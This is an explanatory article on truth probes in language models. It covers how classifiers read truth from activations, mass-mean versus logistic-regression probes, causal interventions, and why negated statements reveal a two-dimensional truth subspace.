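# What "truth" probes in language models measure: truth, likelihood, common belief or the model's own belief

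## Statements, activations and probes

A large language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. A truth probe is a much smaller program that predicts whether a statement is true, using only the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the statement. Probes could be useful because language models produce falsehoods in fluent, confident prose, and a probe might detect some that readers would have no reason to doubt from the wording.

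Research on truth probes trained with human-labeled statements starts with Azaria and Mitchell (2023), *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They trained classifiers on 6,084 true and false statements about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and always tested on a topic left out of training. Average accuracy was 71 percent with one model and 83 percent with another. They concluded that language models represent internally whether a statement is accurate, and that a classifier can extract what the model "believes".

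### From a sentence to a vector

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." as its simplest kind of test case. A transformer, the design behind modern language models, first splits this text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with an identifying number. It often splits longer words into several tokens. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The Paris sentence has only short, common words, so we can count it as eight tokens, one for each of the seven words and one for the full stop.

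The model then assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it, so context can change the vector. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Poulis and colleagues concentrate on, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so our eight tokens produce 256 activations, or a little over a million numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

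A typical truth probe uses one of those 256 activations, taken over the full stop. Information in these models moves only forwards, so the vector over "Paris" cannot reflect the word "France", which comes later, but the vector over the full stop can draw on the whole sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reason in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that if the model computes and stores a judgement about the statement, the place to look for it is the end of the sentence.

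Language models seem to store information about the preceding text at full stops and commas. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth, Geiger and colleagues (2023) overwrote parts of a model's internal state as it processed short stories about characters' moods. Overwriting the commas alone lowered the model's performance by 37 percent, almost as much as overwriting the phrases before them (38 percent). *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports probes that recover a sentence's subject, verb and object from the vector over its full stop. Recovering the content is necessary but not sufficient for finding the sentence's truth there. Some researchers use the last word instead. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it made little difference, while Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, preferred the full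 stop because vectors over the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, with all the sentences ending in "China" together whether true or false.

The choice of layer matters more. With OPT-6.7b, Azaria and Mitchell got their 71 percent at layer 20 of 32 and only 64 percent at the last layer. With LLaMA2-7b, they got 83 percent at the middle layer and 71 percent at the last. They attribute this to early layers processing low-level features of the text and the last layers focusing on predicting the next token.

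Azaria and Mitchell argue that a next-word predictor would register truth because doing so helps it predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is fairly likely to say that people once believed this, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to move on to the other planets. The argument is plausible, but it supports a slightly different conclusion. Whether writers treat a sentence as false helps to predict the continuation, and for most sentences, but not all, this matches whether the sentence is false.

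### Fitting a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) gave linear probes their name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked on image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers, which can be placed at many points in a system without disturbing it. To build a truth probe, researchers label a set of statements 1 (true) or 0 (false), run each statement through the model, and save the activation at a chosen layer and position. They then fit a classifier to some of the saved activations and labels, and keep the rest for testing. Poulis and colleagues, for instance, had 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true, and used 1,116 for training and 478 for testing. The classifier's only input is the activations, not the text, and training it does not change the model.

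A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get a sum, written w·x. Researchers usually subtract the average activation first, so that the data is centered on zero. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability that the statement is true. The weights are usually found by logistic regression, which adjusts them until the probabilities for the training statements are as close as possible to the labels, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. The weights form a vector with as many entries as the activation, so they define a direction in the space of activations. If true and false statements separate along that direction, it is called a truth direction.

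One can also get a direction with no fitting at all. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe's output is then σ(θ·x). This is the difference-in-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing.

Here is the whole calculation for an imaginary model whose activations have two numbers instead of 4,096. The activations are invented.

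| Statement | Label | Activation | After subtracting the average (3, 2) | θ·x | σ(θ·x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (5, 2) | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Tokyo is in Japan. | true | (3, 3) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Paris is in Japan. | false | (3, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Tokyo is in France. | false | (1, 2) | (−2, 0) | −4 | 0.02 |

The true statements average (4, 2.5) and the false ones (2, 1.5), so θ = (2, 1). For the first statement, θ·x is 2×2 + 1×0 = 4, and σ(4) is about 0.98. The probe classifies all four statements correctly. It needs both numbers to do this, because the first is 3 for one true statement and one false one, and the second is 2 for one true statement and one false one. This is why researchers in this area talk about directions rather than single units.

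Logistic regression without regularization, trained on the same four points, converges to a different direction, (1, 2), because all four points are equally far from the boundary when measured along it. Both directions classify every point correctly, yet they are 37 degrees apart. A perfect score on the training statements therefore does not show which direction, if either, the model uses for truth.

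Some probes are nonlinear. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network with three hidden layers. More flexible classifiers can memorise their training examples, so their results may reflect the classifier more than the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this concern. Azaria and Mitchell checked for memorisation by shuffling the labels at random. Their network then fitted 62.5 percent of the training statements, against 86.4 percent with the real labels. This suggests some memorisation, but far too little to explain the result.

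### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of statements a probe classifies correctly. An output above 0.5 usually counts as "true". With equal numbers of true and false statements, guessing gives 50 percent.

Unlike accuracy, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on where the cut-off is placed. It is the chance that a randomly picked true statement gets a higher score than a randomly picked false one. Suppose the two-number probe is applied to four new statements, and θ·x is 5 and 3 for the true ones and 2 and 1 for the false ones. With a cut-off of zero, the probe classifies all four as true, so its accuracy is 50 percent. Its AUROC is 1, the highest possible value, because both true statements score higher than both false ones.

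Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 sentences, which people then fact-checked. At layer 28, their classifier had an accuracy of 64 percent and an AUROC of 0.76. It classified about 70 percent of the sentences as true. Using some of the sentences to choose a better cut-off, about 0.88, raised accuracy on the rest to 71 percent. They suspected that the classifier was labelling any sentence that seemed plausible as true.

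An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, false statements tend to outrank true ones, and at 0 every false statement outranks every true one. Unlike a probe at chance, a probe with an AUROC of 0 separates true from false statements perfectly, but its scores have the wrong sign. Poulis and colleagues found values near 0 at some early layers when they applied a probe trained on plain statements about cities to the same kind of statement with "not" inserted.

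Even a probe's high accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the wording of statements alone, without a language model, to test how well wording predicts truth. The classifiers reached 99 percent accuracy on statements of the form "x is larger than y" about numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, because a sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost always true in such a set. On statements placing cities in countries, the same method reached 46 percent, no better than guessing. A probe's 99 percent accuracy on held-out number comparisons therefore tells us almost nothing about the model, whereas the same accuracy on cities would mean that the activations supply information the training sentences do not.

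The harder test of a probe uses a different kind of statement from those it was trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow a standard example from image recognition, in which a classifier learns to tell cows from camels using photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It does well on similar new photographs but misclassifies a cow on a beach as a camel. Testing a probe on held-out statements from the same set will not uncover a mistake like that, but testing it on a new topic or sentence form might. Current practice reflects this. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects its layer by AUROC but gives priority to how well probes transfer to unfamiliar data.

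### What an intervention adds

All of these scores measure correlation. They show that the labels can be predicted from the activations, but not whether the model uses that information. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing and describes experiments with mixed results. In one, researchers used a probe to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at subject–verb agreement. In another, researchers erased properties that probes could read easily, such as parts of speech, and the model's word predictions did not necessarily get much worse.

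In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model is running and observe the output. In the two-number example, adding θ = (2, 1) to the activation of "Paris is in Japan.", which is (3, 1), gives (5, 2), the activation of "Paris is in France." If the model then labels the false statement as true, the direction plays some part in how it produces that label. If the label doesn't change, the probe may have found information that the activation contains but the model doesn't use at that point. Marks and Tegmark ran interventions like this on real models, and their results are a large part of the evidence for a truth direction.

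Even a successful intervention does not show what the direction represents. Suppose θ actually separated sentences that people often write from sentences they rarely write. If the model relies on familiarity when it answers, adding θ to its activations on "Paris is in Japan." could also flip its answer.

### Labels and what they leave open

That difficulty starts in the first step of the procedure, where researchers looking for truth give the classifier a column of ones and zeros. The probe, as Levinstein and Herrmann put it, is "learning to predict the label, not the actual truth-value". Any property that matches the labels on the training statements would earn the same score, and many properties do when the statements are simple and uncontroversial. For example, "The city of Paris is in France." is true, but it is also a likely string of words and something nearly everyone accepts. Researchers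 cannot easily avoid this problem by using disputed statements, because nobody can label those with confidence.

A probe's target is the property it actually tracks, which may differ from the property its labels record. Proposed targets for truth probes include truth itself, the probability of the words, common opinion, the model's own belief, what the current speaker in a text would assert, and a family of related features, none of them dominant. These proposals make different predictions about more complex statements, and several of the experiments that distinguish them began when a probe that worked on one kind of sentence failed on another. Which proposals do the experiments support? And is a probe's failure evidence that the model represents something other than truth, or only that researchers looked for truth in the wrong place?

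## The case that models represent truth along a direction

The simplest of these proposals is that a model works out whether a statement is true and stores the result along a direction in its activations, where a probe can find it. Marks and Tegmark made the fullest early case for this view, using Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). Earlier probes had failed on changes as small as an added "not", and critics suspected that those probes tracked something that was only correlated with truth. So Marks and Tegmark started with cleaner statements, then tested whether a direction found in one kind of statement also worked in another.

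### Statements in which little varies but truth

They use "truth" to mean factuality, the truth or falsehood of a declarative factual statement. This excludes the correctness of answers to questions, the sincerity of opinions, and obedience to instructions. For example, if a prompt asks for a wrong answer about where Paris is and the text continues "Paris is in Egypt", the continuation follows the instruction, but the statement is still false.

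Each of their curated datasets has one topic and one sentence template. One has statements about which country a city is in, another has translations of Spanish words, and two have number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y"). Others contain the city and translation statements with "not" inserted, or pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or".

Marks and Tegmark tried to remove accidental clues from their data. For the false statements, they drew countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They made each half of the "and" statements true with probability 1/√2 (about 71 percent), so that the whole statement was true half the time. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted Spanish words with several reasonable translations. For harder tests, they added three datasets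 from earlier research, whose statements are more varied and sometimes debatable. For example, "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" is labeled true.

Statements within a curated dataset differ in little besides truth, and the datasets differ from each other in almost every other way. If one direction separates true from false statements about both cities and translations, vocabulary and sentence structure are unlikely to explain the separation.

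### Locating the relevant activations

Before fitting any probes, Marks and Tegmark looked for the activations that influence whether the model labels a statement true or false. They used patching, in which an activation saved from a run on one text is pasted into a run on another. Their first prompt contained two labeled examples (Tokyo is in Japan, TRUE; Hanoi is in Poland, FALSE) and ended with an unlabeled statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada." The second prompt replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the last statement true. They pasted activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run one at a time and measured how far each swap shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

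In the 13B model, the activations that mattered fell into three groups. The first was over the city name and probably encodes which city it is. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the model has already computed its answer, since converting those activations directly into next-word predictions gives "true", "True" and "TRUE". The third was between them, over the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that this group stores whether the statement is true, because it comes after the whole statement and affects the label.

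Patching alone does not establish that, because a vector that held only "Toronto" and "Canada", for the model to compare later, would pass the same test. The largest model also showed the pattern for cities but not for Spanish translations. They still used the hypothesis to choose where to put their probes, and the remaining experiments all use activations from this group.

### What the activations look like

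Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. It doesn't use labels. Marks and Tegmark applied it to activations at the full stop of statements presented alone, with no prompt mentioning truth. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements from each curated dataset formed visibly separate clusters along the first two components.

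No classifier was involved, so overfitting cannot explain the clusters. The design of the datasets partly explains them, because the statements differed in few major ways other than truth. Stronger evidence is that the first principal component of the city statements also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including some of the messier ones.

How the models represented number comparisons changed with model size. In the 7B model, statements clustered by wording, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements each separated into true and false, but in opposite directions. A feature such as "the first number is the bigger one" would produce this pattern, because it matches truth in one dataset and reverses it in the other. In the 70B model, both datasets separated in the same direction. (Negated statements line up with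 their affirmative versions in some layers but not in others.) Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features of a text and large ones represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth. Models in between may represent something like "close association", as between "Beijing" and "China".

### Transfer from one topic to another

They then trained probes on some datasets and tested them on the rest. Besides logistic regression and mass-mean probes, they used contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without labels by requiring the probabilities of two opposite statements to sum to one. When trained only on number comparisons, all three kinds of probe classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly in the 13B and 70B models.

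Wording cannot account for the probes' accuracy. Garg's wording-only classifiers, trained on the same number comparisons, were 49 percent accurate on the translations, while the mass-mean probes were 97 percent accurate in both models. When trained on statements about cities with and without "not" and tested on negated translations, the wording-only classifiers were 50 percent accurate, while the probes were 96 percent accurate in one model and 99 percent in the other.

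Probes transferred better when their training data included opposites. A mass-mean probe trained only on "larger than" statements got 7 percent of "smaller than" statements right in the 13B model, so it had nearly all of them backwards, and 55 percent in the 70B model. Training on both kinds improved accuracy even on unrelated datasets. Marks and Tegmark argue that a feature that goes with truth in one set and falsehood in the other becomes useless to the probe, which then has to rely on features that go with truth in both.

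Probes also transferred better in larger models. Greater factual knowledge alone would not make a direction learned from statements about numbers work on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The model must also represent the two kinds of statement in a similar way, which is the main reason to think the shared property is something as general as truth.

### Why logistic regression can miss the direction

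Several directions can classify the same statements well, as the earlier example with two-number activations showed. Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression tends to pick the wrong one when the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for some other feature, an overlap that may be common in models that represent more features than they have dimensions.

Suppose that in another invented model, truth adds (2, 0) to a statement's activation and falsehood adds (−2, 0). Another feature, unrelated to truth, adds a multiple of (1, 1), where the multiple follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a variance of 4. Each of the activation's two numbers also has random noise with a variance of 1. True statements then average (2, 0) and false ones (−2, 0), so the difference in means is θ = (4, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. But θ classifies only about 81 percent of statements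 correctly, because the other feature also shifts the first number.

Logistic regression gets about 93 percent accuracy with the direction (5, −4). One unit of truth changes the score along this direction by 5, while one unit of the other feature changes it by only 1. But (5, −4) is 39 degrees away from the truth direction, (1, 0). It equals nine times (1, 0) minus four times the other feature's direction, (1, 1), so adding it to an activation raises truth by nine units and also lowers the other feature by four.

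The covariance-corrected mass-mean probe keeps the two jobs apart. To classify new statements from the same dataset, it computes

p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activation varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. Marks and Tegmark compute it after subtracting the average true activation from those of the true statements and the average false activation from those of the false statements, so it excludes the difference between the two averages. In the example, Σ has 5 in both diagonal entries and 4 in the other two, and Σ⁻¹θ points along (5, −4), the direction that logistic regression found. Marks and Tegmark prove that the corrected probe, which uses Σ⁻¹θ, agrees with logistic regression whenever both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance and the data is unlimited. θ itself is still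 a guess at the direction the model uses, and they use it without the correction for statements from a different dataset, where other features may vary in other ways.

### Changing the model's verdict

An intervention can test that guess. Marks and Tegmark gave the models two labeled Spanish translations followed by a third to label TRUE or FALSE. If the third was false, they added a probe's direction to the activations over the end of the statement, and if it was true, they subtracted it. They scaled each direction so that adding it once changes the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. The probes had not been trained on translations.

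They report the outcome as a normalized indirect effect (NIE). Let PD be the model's probability for "TRUE" minus its probability for "FALSE", averaged over statements. PD⁺ is its value for true statements and PD⁻ its value for false ones, both without interference, and PD⁻* is its value for false statements after the intervention. Then

NIE (false→true) = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

If PD⁻ is −0.5, PD⁺ is 0.5 and the intervention raises the value for false statements to 0.35, the NIE is 0.85, because the intervention has closed 85 percent of the gap between PD⁻ and PD⁺. An NIE of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The true→false version swaps the two classes.

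| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Cities and negated cities | CCS | .31 | .73 | .55 | .96 |
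| Larger than | Logistic regression | .28 | .27 | .61 | .96 |
| Larger than | Mass-mean | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Logistic regression | .07 | .13 | .54 | 1.02 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Mass-mean | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Larger than and smaller than | CCS | .08 | .17 | .57 | 1.02 |

In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction trained on cities plus negated cities has NIEs of .85 and .97, compared with .33 and .52 for logistic regression. The two probes classify the translations about equally well, so their accuracy was a poor guide to how strongly each direction affects the output. The advantage of mass-mean probes is much smaller in the 70B model. There, every direction tested makes the model treat true statements as false with an NIE of at least .89, but none exceeds .81 for making it treat false statements as true.

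Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made probes more accurate on translations, but in the 13B model it cut the effect of intervening along the mass-mean direction from .71 to .26. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this, or for why a mass-mean direction trained on likely and unlikely nonfactual text had an effect of .70 in the same model. The second result fits the earlier warning that a successful intervention does not show what a direction represents.

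The causal result extends beyond LLaMA-2. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) used newer models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and SmolLM families. They had each model write for and against a statement, and took the difference between its activations in the true and false cases. Steering along these differences reliably flipped the models' outputs.

### What Marks and Tegmark conceded, and how the direction might arise

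Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed, verifiable or believed by educated people, because the statements they use are simple and uncontroversial.

The best-developed account of how a truth direction could form has the same limit. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that falsehoods cluster. The evidence comes from a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1 percent of the events were false, so if falsehoods were scattered at random, two events from one article would both be false about 0.044 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09 percent. A model that detects one falsehood in a text can therefore predict what comes next slightly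 better.

They then trained very small transformers on made-up facts. Each training text gave two subjects, each followed by an attribute, and the attributes were either both correct or both random. The models first memorized which attribute belongs to which subject. Their representations of true and false texts separated along a direction only later.

In the simplest version, which has a single layer, Ravfogel and colleagues traced the mechanism. The layer combines the attribute it has memorized for the subject with the attribute in the text, giving them opposite signs. If they match, they cancel and leave a shorter vector. The model then rescales all vectors to the same length, which enlarges what remains in the shorter ones. As a result, it predicts the second attribute more confidently after a true statement than after a false one.

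This shows that ordinary next-word training can produce a truth direction, at least in a toy setting. But "true" here means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data, so the same mechanism would mark a widely repeated error as true.

### One boundary for many tasks

Marks and Tegmark's statements were all short and formulaic. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a single hyperplane, the boundary at right angles to a linear probe's direction, could separate correct from incorrect answers across very different tasks. They first trained a logistic regression probe only on TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat human misconceptions. The probe was 82 percent accurate on held-out questions from that test but only 54 percent accurate on eight other datasets.

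They then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, trained probes on 14 of them and tested on the other three tasks: short factual answers, summaries and sentence completions. With LLaMA2-7b-chat, mass-mean probes averaged 70 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for asking the model whether the answer was right and 61 percent for judging by the probability it assigned to the answer. With Mistral-7b, the probes reached 77 percent. The variety of the training data mattered more than its volume, as ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

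So quite different tasks share some information about correctness. It is less clear whether this information lies along one direction in the sense used here, because the probe's input combined several activations. Liu and colleagues joined the outputs of selected attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) from several layers. They also left interventions to future work. The probe's accuracy of 70 percent is far below what Marks and Tegmark got, though part of the shortfall must come from questions the models could not answer themselves.

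### The generality claim in 2025 and 2026

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, went back to simple training statements and made the tests harder. They trained four kinds of probe on single claims about six topics, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B. As a control, they trained the same probes on a copy of the model with random weights. On held-out statements about animals, AUROC was 0.50 to 0.58 for the copy and 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes were not creating the structure they found.

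All the probes transferred to pairs of claims joined by "and" or "or", though on three of the topics they did clearly better with "and". The individual claims had already appeared in the training data, so this was a test of new sentence forms and not of new facts. (Transfer to negated claims was more reliable in more capable models.)

Bao and colleagues also tested the probes on question answering, a bigger change from the simple statements used in training. They gave the model questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, each followed by a right or wrong answer. The probes transferred to both. They generally did better when the prompt began with worked examples, and on MMLU it made almost no difference if three of the five examples were wrong. Probes trained on simple statements tended to have a higher AUROC on MMLU than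 probes trained on MMLU itself, which is hard to explain if they detected only quirks of those statements. The probes also transferred to questions about a supplied passage and to summaries of articles.

It is less clear how useful this is in practice. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question and kept those that a probe rated more likely true than false. The probe kept 80.3 percent of the answers, which raised the share that were correct from 55.3 to 64.1 percent. These figures imply that it kept about 93 percent of the correct answers but also about 65 percent of the wrong ones. Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low bar. They did no interventions, and they suspect that their probes capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief.

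Work from 2026 suggests that truth probes generalize within limits. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and tested it on statements about cities, including negated and compound statements. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its average AUROC was 0.96, rising to 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness. The probe transferred even though arithmetic and geography have less in common than numbers and Spanish vocabulary. It did not transfer well to statements that require counting through a list or doing several sums in a row.

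A single direction can also keep separating true from false statements when the format or the model changes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on plain sentences by Marks and Tegmark's method ranked true statements above false ones inside a chat with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, though the paper warns that the probe may track coherence or likelihood. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction in Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 further-trained versions of the model, where its AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. Performance also seems to depend on the model's knowledge. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that a single direction in small models falls further behind a full linear probe as the share of facts the model cannot produce grows.

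Probes also often fail to transfer, especially in specialized subjects, as *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) documents. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for Llama-3.3-70B missed some kinds of lying when trained on other domains, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. A general direction can therefore exist even when probes trained on narrow data fail to find it. However, that direction could be a sum of several separate features, each useful in some domains, because a probe has thousands of dimensions available to combine them.

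## Negated statements and the two-dimensional truth subspace

Some early truth probes failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks, for a larger model, LLaMA 30B. The probes were 81–83 percent accurate on scientific facts, a topic missing from their training data. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of these facts, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41 percent, depending on the layer. On statements about companies, negation reduced accuracy from 72–77 percent to 43–56 percent.

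Levinstein and Herrmann then made the test easier by training new probes on data that also included the affirmative science facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated science facts was still only 53 to 60 percent. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned "some other feature" that correlated with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones.

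### Why a score below chance is informative

About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe would score about 50 percent if it labeled them at random or labeled them all false. Two signals that cancel out could also produce this score, so it is weak evidence of what a probe tracks.

If a probe scores well below 50 percent, the activations must carry information related to truth and the probe must be applying it with the wrong sign, as with an AUROC near 0. Laubrock (2026) explains this in *Represented but misread* using signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge tells two classes apart from how readily the judge gives one answer. A general bias towards "false" affects all statements alike, so it cannot make the evidence for "true" stronger for false statements than for true ones.

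This helps narrow down the original probes' target. Levinstein and Herrmann's list of possible targets begins with "true and contains no negation". A probe with that target would label every negated statement false and score about 50 percent. A probe that ignored "not" would get a negated fact wrong whenever it got the original right, so it would score about 18 percent. The original probes scored between these two, at 37 to 41 percent, so they seem to have responded mainly, but not only, to the claim being negated.

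Wording alone can also produce scores below chance. Garg's wording-only classifiers scored 35 percent on negated city statements after training on affirmative ones, and 0 percent on "smaller than" statements after training on "larger than" ones. A classifier that has memorized which words go with "true" will be wrong when the same words appear with the opposite label. Such memorization can't easily explain Levinstein and Herrmann's first result, because those probes had not been trained on the science facts in any form. It may have lowered the scores in their second test, where the training data included the affirmative version of every negated fact.

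### How the directions rotate between layers

Marks and Tegmark compared statements about cities with their negations at different layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements separate along the same line in both sets but in opposite directions, so true affirmative statements are at the same end as false negated ones. The two directions are at right angles in middle layers and align in later ones.

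Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers, as well as mid-sized models, represent something like "close association". Adding "not" to "Beijing is in China" leaves the association between the two names unchanged, so association correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. If association is the most prominent feature in a layer, true and false statements will separate in opposite directions in the two sets. If a later layer also computes truth, and truth becomes more prominent than association, the directions will line up. In layers between these, where both features are prominent, the directions can be at right angles.

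### A plane instead of a line

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the same pattern with an equation. They used statements on six topics: cities, Spanish translations, chemical elements, animals, inventors and assorted scientific facts. Each topic had a set of affirmative statements and a set of negated ones. They worked mainly with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and took activations over the full stop at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. They approximate the activation of statement j in set i as

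a_ij ≈ μ_i + τ_ij t_G + τ_ij p_i t_P

Here μ_i is the average activation of set i, which captures the set's topic and sentence form. The truth label τ_ij is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity p_i is +1 for an affirmative set and −1 for a negated one. All the sets share two directions, t_G and t_P. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in every set. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, does so only in affirmative sets. In negated sets it points the opposite way, towards the false statements.

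Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). True and false affirmative statements then differ along t_G + t_P = (1, 2), so a probe trained only on affirmative statements will find that direction.

| Statement | τ | p | Activation minus μ | Score along (1, 2) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
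| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The true negated statement scores 1×1 + 2×(−2) = −3, and the false one scores 3, so the probe gets both wrong. The reversal is weaker than the original separation, because 3 is less than 5. With random noise (standard deviation 2.4) added to each number, the probe would classify about 82 percent of affirmative statements correctly and 29 percent of negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann found broadly similar results.

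The equation also accounts for the rotation. Affirmative statements separate along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two directions is |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_P is longer, the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, and a probe trained on affirmative statements gets negated ones backwards. If the lengths are equal, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the probe is at chance on negated statements, even though the activations contain plenty of information about truth. If t_G is longer, the probe transfers. Poulis and colleagues found that t_P dominates in early layers of a similar model and t_G in later ones, with the two about equal at layer 12, so they regard the plane as a transitional stage.

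### Fitting the two directions

To estimate t_G and t_P, Bürger and colleagues used least squares, which picks the vectors that make the total squared distance between the actual and approximated activations as small as possible. They took equal numbers of statements from each set. When true and false statements are balanced as well, the solution is simple. Let Δ_A be the average true activation minus the average false one for affirmative statements, and let Δ_N be the same difference for negated statements. Then

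t_G = (Δ_A + Δ_N)/4 and t_P = (Δ_A − Δ_N)/4

In the example, Δ_A is (2, 4) and Δ_N is (2, −4), from which we recover (1, 0) and (0, 2). Training a difference-in-means probe on all four statements gives (2, 0), which has the same direction as t_G. The mass-mean probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on cities plus negated cities therefore already estimated a version of t_G for one topic.

This depends on having similar numbers of affirmative and negated statements. In Levinstein and Herrmann's second test, the 550 negated statements made up only about 3 percent of the training data. If the two-number example had the same share of negated statements, the difference in means would point along (1, 1.87) and the true negated statement would still score about −2.7. Their neural networks could combine directions in more complicated ways, but classifying the negated statements correctly would have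 reduced their training loss only slightly.

Bürger and colleagues tested both directions on topics not used to fit them. Classifying by t_G gave high accuracy for both affirmative and negated statements. Classifying by t_P also gave high accuracy for affirmative statements, but its accuracy for negated ones was close to zero.

They then tried to count how many directions the sets share. Within each set, they averaged the activations for true statements and for false statements separately, to remove variation unrelated to truth, and applied principal component analysis. For affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60 percent of the remaining variance. With negated statements included, it took two components to explain just over 60 percent, and these were close to t_G and t_P (cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93, where 1 means the same direction). Including statements joined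 by "and" or "or" did not add a third large component. The same two-dimensional structure appeared in Gemma-7B-Instruct, LLaMA2-13B-chat and the base version of LLaMA3-8B.

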